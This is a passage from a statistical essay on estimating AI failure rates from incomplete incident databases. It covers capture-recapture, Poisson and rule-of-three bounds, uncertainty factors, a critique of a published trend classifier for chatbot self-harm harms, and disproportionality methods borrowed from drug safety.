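No published study appears to apply capture-recapture to AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on using the method to correct disease rates, but they do not use the method in their self-harm estimate. According to the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News*, Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed using it on similar data to correct for underreporting in their field.

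Allmendinger and colleagues have already done much of the work for a first attempt. They merged AIM, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository into 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of which were only in AIM. The other 2,872 were in at least one of the two smaller databases, which an analyst could treat as a single list. To apply the formula, the analyst then needs only the number of those 2,872 that were also in AIM. If half were, AIM had 7,565 incidents and the estimated total is 15,130. If a quarter were, the estimated total is 27,388.

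Neither figure would be an estimate of all AI incidents, because AIM and the AI Incident Database probably draw on much of the same news. Suppose journalists report 400 of 2,000 incidents. One database picks up 30% of the reported incidents and another independently picks up 20%, so they contain 120 and 80 incidents, with 24 in common. The formula gives 400, which is the correct number of reported incidents but leaves out the 1,600 that journalists never covered. The odds ratio across all 2,000 incidents is about 8, even though neither database copied from the other.

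An estimate from two news-based databases therefore corrects mainly for the last stages of reporting, where a published story fails to reach a database. It does little to correct for harms that nobody detected, traced to AI or told a journalist about, some of which have no chance of appearing on either list. If hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants who never learn that AI was involved, the lists don't change, so neither does the estimate. At best, the estimate gives the fraction reported among incidents that could have reached the news. If only one failure in ten could have done so, a reporting fraction of 44% for those incidents means that 4.4% of all failures were reported.

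Differences in prominence lower the estimate further, because a fatal crash is likely to be in both databases, while an incident covered only by a small story in a local newspaper may be in neither. Splitting incidents by severity, country and language would help, but the groups that most need correcting would have the smallest overlap.

### Matching AI incidents

Matching errors probably push the estimate in the opposite direction. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline gives the number of workers treated, 54, and another the number who went to hospital, 24. Someone comparing two databases by number of victims could easily take these for separate incidents.

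Russo and colleagues used 3,805 reports of 815 incidents in the AI Incident Database to test software that ranks existing incidents by how closely they resemble a new report. Including the full description as well as the title improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points, so comparing headlines alone would miss many matches. Every missed match increases the estimated number of unseen incidents. AIM's duplicates and Allmendinger and colleagues' decision to keep records separate when in doubt raise the estimate further.

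Gadrich and Katriel offer a way to avoid matching altogether when two inspectors examine many items. The number of faults varies between items, and items with more faults tend to give both inspectors higher counts. The covariance, a measure of how far the two counts rise and fall together, can replace the overlap:

average faults per item = (inspector A's average × inspector B's average) ÷ covariance

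An analyst could treat months as items and databases as inspectors, but this would need a lot of data. In simulations with 10 faults per item and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the estimates still had a standard deviation of about 2.5 after 100 items, and 100 months is more than eight years. The counts might also rise together because journalists became more interested in AI, which would increase the covariance and make the estimate too low.

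The databases also define incidents differently. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 incidents affecting American workers in AIM but only 57 labour-related incidents in the AI Incident Database. AIM's software labelled 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats, whereas Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AI Incident Database count. The searches also covered different periods and countries. These differences make the two counts unsuitable for the formula, even if the entries are matched carefully.

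Even a correct total would be a count of incidents, not of people harmed. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem by estimating both how many incidents are missing and how large they were. Large AI incidents are probably easier to find than small ones, so multiplying the number of missing incidents by the average size of the known ones would overstate the missing harm.

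### What a third list adds

A third list can show how the first two depend on each other, at least for the incidents on it. Suppose an analyst obtains list C, with 212 incidents from court records, and compares it with lists A and B.

| | On A and B | Only on A | Only on B | On neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On list C | 6 | 24 | 14 | 168 |
| Not on list C | 18 | 72 | 42 | Unknown |

Among incidents on list C, the odds ratio between A and B is (6 × 168) ÷ (24 × 14) = 3. If it is also 3 among incidents not on C, the number missing from all three lists is 3 × 72 × 42 ÷ 18 = 504. The three lists together contain 344 incidents, so the total is 848, the same as in the two-list example with an odds ratio of 3.

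The "if" carries a lot of weight. The standard three-list model assumes that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same for incidents on the third list and for those not on it. Nobody can check this, because the incidents that would settle it are not on any list. The same seven known counts are compatible with very different totals:

| Odds ratio among incidents not on list C | On no list | Total |
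|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 512 |
| 3 | 504 | 848 |
| 6 | 1,008 | 1,352 |

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains why this holds for any number of lists. The probability of the data has two parts. One describes how the known incidents divide among the possible combinations of lists, and it depends only on how common each combination is among known incidents. The other describes how many incidents are known. If *p*₀ is the share of incidents on no list, the expected number of known incidents is *N* × (1 − *p*₀). An analyst can choose a *p*₀ of 33%, 59% or 75% and get totals of about 512, 848 or 1,352, all of which predict 344 known incidents and the same division among the lists. The analyst can choose between these totals only by making an assumption that links the known incidents to the unknown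 ones.

The choice made a large difference for civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. Four lists together contained 4,400 victims. Two of them, from interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, had 1,528 and 685 victims, with 108 in common. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues considered these two lists roughly independent because the interviewers had worked in similar areas and had not tried to include or avoid each other's witnesses. The two-list formula gives 9,691 deaths, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. The standard assumption for four lists gives 16,941, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579.

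Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower estimate but acknowledge that the two lists may be positively dependent. If they are, an odds ratio of only 1.4 would raise the estimate to about 12,900. They conclude that researchers who cannot justify an assumption should not publish an estimate. Their argument also weakens the case for the correction for American police killings, because Lum and Ball took their odds ratios from models of this kind, including one for Kosovo. More lists do not remove the difficulty. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the standard assumption becomes harder to interpret beyond three lists, and it therefore becomes harder to defend.

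The AIAAIC repository is the obvious third list for AI, but it may miss many of the same failures as the AI Incident Database. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, both depend on voluntary submissions. Their scopes also differ, because the AIAAIC repository accepts "controversies" related to AI as well as incidents. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to AIM, and these would make a better third list if the OECD kept them separate from the news. The standard assumption would still be doubtful. Incidents that reach court tend to be prominent, so the news databases may contain most of them and show little dependence within that group. If dependence is stronger among the obscure incidents that never reach court, the three-list estimate will be too low.

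### From missing failures to missing deployments

Capture-recapture can still help separate a change in reporting from a change in failures. Suppose the lists of 120 and 80 incidents grow to 180 and 120 the next year, with 54 incidents in common. The number of known incidents rises by 40%, from 176 to 246, but the estimated total is still 180 × 120 ÷ 54 = 400, so more reporting would explain the whole increase. This conclusion is also sensitive to dependence between the lists, and the resulting bias does not cancel out even if the odds ratio stays constant. If the odds ratio were 3 in both years, the totals would be 848 and 708, and failures would have fallen by 17%.

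None of this shows how much people used the systems. The method can help estimate exposure only if the analyst applies it to lists of deployed systems instead of lists of failures. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) mentions registers of public-sector AI in the European Union, Amsterdam, Helsinki and Chile. To use a city's register, the analyst needs a second incomplete list of that city's systems, such as one compiled from purchasing records. Comparing Amsterdam's register with Helsinki's would not help, since each covers a different city's systems.

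Suppose the register has 60 systems, the purchasing records show 50, and 20 are on both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150, of which 60 are on neither list. If all the systems ran for a year and had 30 known failures between them, there were 0.2 reported failures per system-year. Dividing by only the 90 listed systems would give 0.33. Large, expensive systems are probably more likely to be on both lists, so 150 may be too low. If the odds of being on one list were three times as high for systems on the other list as for systems not on it, there would be 270 systems and 0.11 reported failures per system-year.

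## Calculating a rate and its uncertainty

With a count of reports, a reporting fraction and an estimate of use, an analyst can calculate a failure rate:

failure rate = reports ÷ (reporting fraction × exposure)

The hypothetical translation service had 10 million uses and 50 reports in its first year, and 5% of its failures reached a database. Its failure rate was 50 ÷ (0.05 × 10 million), or 100 failures per million uses. The rate needs an uncertainty interval because a real analyst would have to estimate the 5%, and probably the 10 million, and because the number of reports depends partly on chance.

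### Chance variation in the count

Suppose first that the analyst knows the exposure exactly and the data include every failure. The count still varies by chance. If failures are rare and independent of each other, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the expected count. A count of 50 therefore has a standard deviation of about √50, or 7.

The US National Center for Health Statistics uses this distribution for death rates. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, give spreadsheet formulas for the 95% interval around a count *D*:

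lower limit = GAMMAINV(0.025, *D*, 1)

upper limit = GAMMAINV(0.975, *D* + 1, 1)

Dividing both limits by the exposure gives the interval for the rate.

| Failures counted | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 37 to 66 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Mengesha and colleagues found one case of chatbot-related self-harm in 2024 and three in 2025 in the cleaned OECD data. The first two rows show that we can infer little from this rise. The Center would not publish a rate for either year, because it suppresses any death rate that is based on fewer than 10 deaths or has an interval wider than 160% of the rate. Ten deaths in a population of known size give an interval width of 136% of the rate, so the second test matters mainly when something besides the count is uncertain.

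The Poisson interval is too narrow when failures come in groups. If one faulty update caused 30 of the 50 failures and the other 20 were unrelated, the variance of the count is roughly the sum of the squared group sizes, 30² + 20 × 1² = 920. The standard deviation is then about 30, compared with about 7 under the Poisson assumption.

### When nobody has seen a failure

A count of zero still gives an upper limit. If each use has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small *p*. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure, so the upper 95% bound is

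3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that showing a failure is very rare by testing alone takes a great many runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that showing a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure.

The rule also applies to safety tests, in which researchers send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 requests, so a perfect score, meaning no harmful replies, puts the upper bound on the harm rate at about 0.6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a score should shift the odds between two possible harm rates. It divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. When the lower rate is half the higher one,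 even a perfect score on 100,000 requests could not halve the odds of a higher rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Across the roughly 31 billion messages that ChatGPT users may send each week, a rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would mean more than 400,000 failures.

These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Five hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one independent trial than to 500. A bound calculated from requests that researchers wrote does not apply to the requests people make in real use.

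The bound also depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before reading anything into a count of zero. For an incident database, the analyst can build this into the formula:

upper bound = 3 ÷ (reporting fraction × exposure)

If the translation service had 10 million uses and no reports, the simple rule would give an upper bound of 0.3 failures per million uses. If 5% of failures are reported, the bound rises to 6 per million.

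Readers can easily mistake the bound for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, and advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to say how common they are. A side effect that nobody had in a trial of 3,000 patients could be recorded as affecting up to 1 in 1,000, even if the true figure were 1 in a million.

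### Adding doubt about use and reporting

For most AI systems, chance accounts for a small part of the uncertainty in the rate. The analyst can describe doubt about exposure and the reporting fraction with an uncertainty factor, a number *u* such that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate times *u*. An exposure estimate of 10 million with a factor of 1.5 gives a range of 6.7 million to 15 million.

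A log-normal distribution suits such a range because the logarithm of the quantity then follows an ordinary bell curve. The quantity can never be negative, and being twice too high is as likely as being twice too low. If the range is to hold 95% of the probability, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln *u* ÷ 1.96

When the analyst multiplies or divides independent quantities, the variances of their logarithms add, so the combined factor follows from

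(ln *u*)² = (ln *u*₁)² + (ln *u*₂)² + (ln *u*₃)²

For the translation service, suppose the analyst assigns an uncertainty factor of 1.5 to exposure and 3 to the reporting fraction, which could then be anywhere from 1.7% to 15%. The Poisson variation in 50 reports is roughly equivalent to a factor of 1.32.

| Source of error | Uncertainty factor | (ln *u*)² | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in 50 reports | 1.32 | 0.08 | 5% |
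| Exposure | 1.5 | 0.16 | 11% |
| Reporting fraction | 3 | 1.21 | 83% |
| Combined | 3.3 | 1.45 | 100% |

The estimate is still 100 failures per million uses, but the interval runs from 30 to 333. Because the squares add, the largest error dominates, and work on the others achieves little:

| Improvement | Interval, failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| None | 30 to 333 |
| The company publishes its exact number of uses | 32 to 311 |
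| Ten times as many reports, from ten times as much use | 31 to 324 |
| The analyst learns the reporting fraction to within a factor of 1.5 | 53 to 189 |

An exact usage figure barely helps here, but it would help much more if the reporting fraction were well known or if usage were uncertain by a factor of 10.

A factor of 3 for reporting is not especially pessimistic. In the capture-recapture example, dependence between the two lists was enough to lower the reporting fraction from 44% to 21%. (For large reporting fractions the log-normal distribution works badly, because 44% with a factor of 3 would extend to 132%.)

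### Why a trend can be firmer than a level

An analyst who cannot say whether the rate is 30 or 333 may still be able to say whether it rose. The change between two years is

rate₂ ÷ rate₁ = (reports₂ ÷ reports₁) × (reporting fraction₁ ÷ reporting fraction₂) × (exposure₁ ÷ exposure₂)

If the analyst's figure for the reporting fraction is three times too high in both years, the error cancels in the ratio of the two years' rates. Errors in greenhouse gas inventories can cancel in a similar way. Guidance from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, put the uncertainty in a developed country's emissions for a single year at around 20%. Early evidence suggested that the uncertainty in the trend could be only a few per cent, because a method that overestimates a source one year will probably overestimate it the next.

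Suppose the translation service has 100 reports and 20 million uses in its second year, so the estimated rate does not change. The interval around that result depends on how the errors in the two years are related:

| Errors in exposure and the reporting fraction | Second-year rate ÷ first-year rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Identical in both years | 0.71 to 1.4 |
| Unrelated in the two years | 0.18 to 5.4 |

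If the errors are the same in both years, they cancel out of the trend, and only the chance variation in the counts remains. If the errors are unrelated, the trend is less certain than the first year's rate because it contains two sets of errors. In this example, the trend is more certain than that rate only if the correlation between the two years' errors is above about 0.5.

The narrow interval is misleading if the bias has changed. If publicity raised the reporting fraction from 5% to 10% between the two years, the true rate halved, from 100 to 50 per million. An analyst who assumed a constant fraction would report no change, with an interval of 0.71 to 1.4 that excludes the true ratio of 0.5.

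Abraham and colleagues found signs of such changes when they compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports. Besides finding a weak monthly correlation, they sorted each month of both series into phases such as "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 13 of 85 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance. An algorithm that detects lasting shifts found five in the collision reports, only two of which also appeared in the database. The low agreement between phases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could have agreed in at most 39. The results do not prove that the reporting fraction changed, but they give an analyst no grounds for assuming that it was constant.

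### The trajectory classifier

Mengesha and colleagues built a classifier that compares two periods and attaches a weight to each possible trend. It takes four estimates, the total harm and the exposure in each period, and an uncertainty factor for each. Harm divided by exposure is the failure rate, and the two trends together give four categories:

| | Failure rate falling | Failure rate rising |
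|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

An "escalating" case calls for urgent investigation and perhaps regulation, while a "concentrating" case calls for protecting the smaller group still exposed. None of the categories shows how much harm there is. Even in a "mitigating" case, total harm can grow if exposure rises faster than the failure rate falls.

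The classifier works in four steps:

1. It draws each of the four quantities at random from its own log-normal distribution. If an incident database gives a minimum for harm, it discards draws below that minimum.
2. For each set of draws, it calculates the change in exposure, ln(*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁), and the change in the failure rate, ln(*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁) − ln(*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁).
3. If either change is between −0.05 and 0.05, or roughly 5% in either direction, it counts the set as unclassifiable. Otherwise the set goes into one of the four categories. The researchers call this range the indifference band.
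4. After many draws, it lowers the weight of the four categories if the direction of either trend is in doubt.

The first three steps can give almost every draw a category even when nobody knows which way exposure is going. For example, if exposure rises in 51% of draws and falls in 49%, few draws land in the narrow band. In the last step, the classifier therefore calculates a directional confidence for each trend, which is the gap between the share of draws in which it rises and the share in which it falls. The classifier multiplies the two confidences, divides the resulting weight among the four categories in proportion to their draws, and gives the rest to "unclassifiable".

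For chatbots and self-harm, the inputs are the totals from the estimate of use: 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with 2.4 million and 4 million bad responses. Mengesha and colleagues chose uncertainty factors of 1.5 for exposure and 2 for harm. The minimum from the AI Incident Database, 10,014 for 2025, is too far below 4 million to have any effect. Without such a minimum, the results follow from the normal distribution, with no need for random draws:

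| | Exposure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, 2025 ÷ 2024 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 95% interval | 1.7 to 5.3 | 0.18 to 1.7 |
| Share of draws that rise | Over 99.9% | 13.6% |
| Share of draws that fall | Under 0.1% | 82.3% |
| Directional confidence | Almost 100% | 68.8% |

Before the adjustment, "mitigating" gets about 82% of the draws, "escalating" 14% and "unclassifiable" 4%. The adjustment leaves 68.8% of the total for the first two categories, with 59.0% going to "mitigating" and 9.7% to "escalating", and gives "unclassifiable" the other 31.2%. The published weights are 58.6%, 9.8% and 31.6%. The small differences probably come from rounded totals and random draws.

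The adjusted weights, 58.6% for chatbots becoming safer per conversation and 31.6% for little change, express caution and have no simple meaning as probabilities. On the model's own assumptions, the probability that the failure rate per conversation fell by more than about 5% is 82%, and the probability that it changed little is about 4%.

The result is also weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, which is that a change should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it. The failure rate fell by a factor of 1.8, less than the factor of 2 uncertainty they assumed for a single harm total.

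### When harm is calculated from exposure

The classifier draws harm and exposure independently. That is reasonable when they come from separate sources, as in the researchers' robotaxi analysis, which took crashes from official filings and mileage from other estimates. For chatbots, they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of responses that were bad. Dividing by exposure then undoes the multiplication:

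failure rate = (conversations × share of bad responses) ÷ conversations = share of bad responses

If ChatGPT had half the assumed number of American users, both totals would halve and the failure rate would stay the same. The 44% fall in the failure rate therefore reflects a fall in the average share of bad responses, from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Exposure affects this fall only through timing, because more of 2025's conversations took place after the August update. If use had been level throughout the year, the 2025 average would have been 40%.

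Independent draws ignore this link and produce impossible results. In about 11% of the draws for 2024, there are more bad conversations than conversations.

Drawing conversations and harm independently is a mistake that makes the published result too cautious, given its inputs. When two quantities tend to be too high or too low together, independent draws overstate the uncertainty in their ratio. Kochanek and colleagues knowingly accept the same error for infant mortality, where births and infant deaths rise together, because it only widens the interval. The correction here assumes that the factor of 2 for harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for conversations, which leaves a factor of about 1.75 for the share of bad responses. Drawing conversations and shares instead of conversations and harm raises "mitigating" from 59% to about 80%.

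The correction does not fix errors in the shares themselves. The table below applies the corrected method to two of the alternative assumptions tested earlier, with results rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Assumptions | Change in failure rate | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | −44% | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Corrected for shared exposure | −44% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
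| Corrected, but other companies' chatbots did not improve | −29% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Corrected, but GPT-4o responded badly 17% of the time | −15% | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The last row, which relies on the clinicians' ratings for OpenAI, matters most. It implies about 0.7 million bad responses in 2024, below the range of 1.2 million to 4.8 million given by an uncertainty factor of 2. Mengesha and colleagues give no method for choosing uncertainty factors and describe theirs as rough estimates.

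OpenAI's other test results leave it unclear how much ChatGPT's replies improved. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how often replies from the August and October models broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm. Unsafe replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% in tests about intent to self-harm (a 47% fall) and from 19.5% to 11.0% in tests about self-harm instructions (a 44% fall). Both falls are smaller than the 61% in the test behind the original estimate. Neither comparison includes GPT-4o, which was the default model for most of the two years.

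The classification rests mainly on how far chatbots' replies improved, and more precise user counts would not help to settle that.

### When to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, so they accept an uncertainty factor of up to 10. If the errors in two periods are independent and both have the factor *u*, the interval around the change has a factor of *u* to the power of √2. The quantity then has to change 2.7-fold before the interval rules out the possibility of no change if *u* is 2, and 26-fold if *u* is 10. An estimate that meets their threshold can therefore still be useless for measuring a trend.

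The rule can also be too strict, because it ignores errors that cancel. The researchers' analysis of deepfake investment scams in the United States is an example. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud in 2025 that mentioned AI, and about 62,000 about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation, so there could have been 1.24 million victims. The highest of these figures is about 280 times the lowest, so the estimate of the number of victims fails the test.

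The trend in harm is less uncertain. Complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. If victims were equally likely to complain in both years, the number of victims also rose by about half. The number of deepfake fraud victims rose by the same proportion if deepfakes were used in the same share of frauds each year, but that share probably grew.

Abstention is necessary because there is no count of the Americans exposed to such scams. Security companies report a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024, and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres between 2024 and 2025, but these figures cover different periods, places and kinds of fraud from those in the question. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure grew faster than harm, which would make the case "mitigating", but they label it unclassifiable because they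 cannot quantify either trend.

It is unclear whether harm from AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms is rising or falling. In Verizon's data, confirmed breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 in the year ending in October 2024 to 50 in the year ending in October 2025. The Poisson intervals are 97 to 140 and 37 to 66, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year, and breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of these were at firms of unknown size, 648 in the first year and 892 in the second. If large firms accounted for the same share of those breaches in both years, and that share was more than about 27%, breaches at large firms rose.

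None of the sources records whether attackers used AI in these breaches. The researchers assume that nearly all sophisticated attackers now do, so they don't have to estimate how that share changed. They estimate that 1,500 to 2,500 firms worldwide were large enough to be targets, but they could not estimate how many attacks those firms faced. They suggest that government authorities may be able to do better, because financial firms report incidents to them directly.

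## Comparing systems when no usage figure can be found

An analyst who has no estimate of use cannot calculate a failure rate, but can still make some comparisons from incident reports. These comparisons need a substitute for the missing number, such as a judgement about how fast use could have grown, reports of another kind, or data on the same product from a few weeks earlier. Most of these methods come from drug and road safety, and researchers have barely begun to apply them to AI.

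### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis works backwards from the change in reports. If the failure rate was the same in two periods, then

reports₂ ÷ reports₁ = (exposure₂ ÷ exposure₁) × (reporting fraction₂ ÷ reporting fraction₁)

The left-hand side is the break-even factor, the factor by which use and reporting together must have grown if the systems became neither safer nor more dangerous. The analyst cannot measure this growth but may be able to judge whether growth of that size is plausible.

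Monthly additions to the AI Incident Database rose from about 34 to about 60 in the year to autumn 2026, so the break-even factor is 1.8. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a factor of 1.6, from about 760 million in September 2025 (interpolating linearly between the July and December counts) to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. If AI use as a whole grew as fast, a rise of about 13% in use per person, or in the share of failures that reach the database, would account for the rest of the increase. Either is plausible, so the extra entries are no evidence that AI systems fail more often. The failure rate may even have fallen if use per person or reporting grew by much more than 13%. ChatGPT's user count is also only a rough proxy for use of the systems in the database, which covers cars, deepfakes and facial recognition.

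When incident counts grow much faster than usage, the gap can reveal a problem with the data. Before cleaning, the OECD's count of self-harm cases involving chatbots was 9.6 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. The estimated number of relevant conversations only tripled, so reporting would also have had to triple to explain the rise. An analyst who sees this should look for duplicates. After cleaning, the count rose from one to three, which matches the growth in conversations, although counts this small could easily match by chance.

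A rough minimum for user growth is sometimes enough to show that the rate of reported failures per user fell. If failure reports about a product rose by 20% in a year in which its users at least doubled, that rate fell by at least 40%.

The same calculation works for two products. A chatbot with nine times as many reports as another is equally safe if it has nine times the use, or three times the use and three times the chance that a failure gets into the news. Comparing products is harder than judging a trend, because a famous product and an obscure one may differ greatly in both use and news coverage.

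Break-even analysis can show how much growth in use would explain the reports, but not whether that growth happened. People who write about AI incidents seem to have used it only informally, as when Santoro points out that a doubled count may reflect doubled deployment.

### Disproportionality analysis

Instead of estimating use from sales, drug regulators often compare reports of side effects with one another. In disproportionality analysis, they check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Here is the same comparison for two invented chatbots:

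| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 (*a*) | 70 (*b*) | 100 |
| Chatbot B | 20 (*c*) | 180 (*d*) | 200 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the usual measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares shares of reports, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds:

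PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = 30% ÷ 10% = 3

ROR = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*) = (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 3.9

Under one common rule, a combination of drug and side effect counts as a signal if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. A larger chi-square means that chance is a less likely explanation. Chatbot A easily meets these criteria, with a chi-square of about 18 and a 95% interval for the PRR of 1.8 to 5.0.

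Neither measure includes the number of conversations, so very different situations can produce these reports. Suppose chatbot B has 10 million conversations.

| Situation | A's conversations | A's self-harm reports per million | A's other reports per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse on self-harm | 3.9 million | 7.7 | 18 |
| A merely has fewer reports of other kinds | 15 million | 2 | 4.7 |
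| A is better on everything | 30 million | 1 | 2.3 |
| *For comparison: chatbot B* | *10 million* | *2* | *18* |

The PRR is 3 in all three situations. In the second, A's developer may have fixed most of its privacy leaks and wrong answers, so self-harm makes up a larger share of the remaining reports.

In the first situation, A has 3.9 times as many self-harm reports per conversation as B, which matches the ROR and not the PRR. This is because the number of conversations cancels out of the ROR:

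ROR = (A's self-harm reports per use ÷ B's) ÷ (A's other reports per use ÷ B's)

If the two chatbots have the same number of other reports per use, the ROR is the ratio of their self-harm reports per use. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* recommends the ROR for this reason. The paper treats the other reports as a control group, so the analyst can leave out any that are unlikely to reflect use. The ROR also would not change if A's fame made every kind of failure by A twice as likely to reach the news.

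Publicity about one particular harm does not cancel out when systems are compared. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading results in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of nearly 40 million reports about medicines and vaccines. For each combination of drug and side effect, they compared the number of reports with the number expected if the side effect were as common among reports about that drug as in the rest of the database. Up to 1998, there was one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper had linked the two, there were 42, compared with an expected 0.4.

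Lawsuits can have a similar effect. VigiBase had 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, in people who took the cancer drug docetaxel, against an expected 101. About 95% listed the same seven complaints, probably because they came from a single court case. Excluding reports with that pattern left 67, fewer than the expected 97. Chatbots and suicide have attracted heavy press coverage and lawsuits, so reports about them could be misleading in the same ways.

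Differences in who uses a product can also create a false signal. Growth problems appeared three times as often as expected in reports about the polio vaccine, but the excess disappeared once Fusaroli and colleagues compared children of the same age. Similarly, a chatbot popular with teenagers might look unusually dangerous only because teenagers have different problems from adults.

The comparison group matters even more for AI, because incident databases mix very different technologies. Drug researchers usually compare one drug with everything else in the database. Suppose an analyst does the same with the two chatbots after 700 reports of deepfake scams, none involving self-harm, enter the database. Only 2% of the reports not about A now involve self-harm, so A's PRR rises from 3 to 13.5. B's rises from 0.33 to 2.7, which makes B a signal too, although neither chatbot has changed.

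Reports about a well-known cause can also hide a signal for another product. Statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of a serious form of muscle breakdown. These reports raised the expected number so much that the antidepressant venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed them, venlafaxine's signal appeared in 2003. If most self-harm reports concerned ChatGPT, they could hide a problem with a smaller chatbot in the same way.

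The FDA has acted on most of the potential safety signals it found in drug reports. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 that the agency drew from its reporting database between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021, and 78% of those led to regulatory action, usually a change to the drug's label. The 78% doesn't measure how often the signals were correct, because a regulator may change a label as a precaution. Published studies supported the FDA's action for only 17 of the 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015 that had relevant research. The signals also did not necessarily come from a PRR or ROR.

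*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* tested disproportionality analysis more directly, on drug reactions that take a long time to appear. The method detected 60% to 87% of the real reactions, depending on the number of reports and the delay, and at least 93% of its signals were correct. It would probably do worse on AI incidents, which are far fewer and lack the standard medical terms that drug researchers use to group reports.

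Even a correct signal reveals little about the size of a risk. Cutroneo and colleagues mention a few studies that found a weak correlation between these ratios and the true relative risk, and they criticise researchers who use the ratios to rank drugs by safety. A missing signal does not prove that a drug is safe. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has fewer reports of sensitivity to light than expected, but researchers identified a likely link from 16 detailed cases, including two in which the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again.

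Disproportionality analysis can therefore show which combinations of product and harm deserve a closer look, but not which product is more dangerous. There seems to be no published disproportionality analysis that uses an AI incident database. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a related framework for using individual reports to find systemic harms, and cites work on both vaccine reports and the AI Incident Database.

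The closest application concerns self-driving cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in companies' reports on automated vehicles with the mix in police-reported crashes of human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share for driverless vehicles, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted. As with chatbot A, the share alone is ambiguous, because it would also be low if automated vehicles had the usual number of single-vehicle crashes and many more of other kinds. Jang acknowledges this and notes that research using mileage data for one company, Waymo, points to a real reduction.

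### Quasi-induced exposure

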